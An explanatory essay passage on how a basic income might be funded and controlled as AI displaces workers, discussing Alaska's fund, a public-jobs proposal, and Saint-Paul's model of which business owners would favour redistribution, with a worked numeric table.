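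Who controls the payments may matter most in the long run. The legislature decides the size of a basic income or a negative income tax, and can cut either in a single vote. Politicians can also reduce the payments from a fund. Since 2016, Alaska's have paid less than the traditional formula would give because they wanted the money for other spending. People with shares in their own names don't depend on a yearly budget, though they can sell the shares in a bad month and end up with nothing. Workers who get shares from their employer could lose their wages and their savings together.

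Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather keep people in work than compensate them for losing it. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes spending some of the gains from AI on new jobs in care, education and public services. Athey and Scott Morton favour something similar. Public jobs would also raise the lowest wages, because a woman who can get $20 an hour in a nursery won't work as a housekeeper for $12. For this to work, the government would have to pay well and keep hiring, so her bargaining power would again depend on whoever writes the budget.

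### Why some owners might want a basic income

People sometimes say that owners will support a basic income because they need customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) works out when this would be true in a model where a few owners control the government.

Everyone in the model buys goods in the same order, from necessities such as bread up to things like holidays, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner with a modern production method, but anyone can make it by an older, more expensive one. The owner charges what the old method costs, so customers gain nothing from the better technology. Before AI, modern production needs a fixed number of skilled staff, whose salaries support a middle class. The owner needs enough customers to cover those salaries, as the factory did in Murphy and colleagues' argument about market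 size. AI then replaces all the skilled staff, which makes their skills worthless and leaves every worker earning the same low wage.

Suppose the wage is $100, and each good sells for $10 and costs $4 to make by the modern method. Workers can afford the first ten goods on the list. A tax on profits can pay for a basic income, which lets workers buy goods further up the list.

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each worker buys | Bread maker's profit per worker | Profit per worker of the owner of the 12th good | Profit per worker of the owner of the 15th good |
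|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | $6.00 | None | None |
| 28% | $20 | 12 | $4.33 | $4.33 | None |
| 56% | $50 | 15 | $2.67 | $2.67 | $2.67 |

The bread maker sells to everyone anyway and wants no tax. The owner of the 12th good wants a tax of 28%, just enough for people to afford that good, and the owner of the 15th wants 56%. In general, if *w* is the wage, *p* the price, *c* the modern cost and *j* the good's place in the list, its owner prefers a tax rate of

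(*p* − *w*/*j*) ÷ (*p* − *c*)

or no tax when this is negative. The tax partly pays for itself, because each new good that people can afford brings in more profit to tax.

Some owners might prefer to restrict AI, which would preserve skilled workers' salaries. Saint-Paul calls this *post-Fordism*, after Henry Ford, who paid his workers more than he had to. An owner who could decide policy alone would usually choose a basic income, since it creates customers without giving up AI's savings. Restricting AI becomes attractive when the government can't collect enough tax.

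The outcome is harsher when owners compete by lobbying. Makers of necessities have the largest markets and can pay politicians the most. If lobbying decides both AI and the tax, they get AI with no redistribution, because owners' combined profits are highest without the tax. In the table, those profits are $60 per worker with no tax, $52 with the 28% tax and $40 with the 56% tax. Someone who holds shares in every company, as many rich people do through index funds, would therefore oppose the basic income even though it creates new customers.

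Saint-Paul's model leaves out things that could change its result. Its owners are so few that their own purchases don't count, so they hire no servants and support no luxury market. They also don't fear riots or lost elections. Most workers can't vote for a tax, although Saint-Paul notes that giving weight to the owners of goods higher up the list has much the same effect as giving workers more influence. Real companies can also sell abroad. But the model gives a good reason to doubt that owners as a group will pay people to have customers. The owners who would gain from doing so sell things people stop buying when they lose a good salary, such as holidays or restaurant meals, and they would have to outspend the companies that sell food and electricity.
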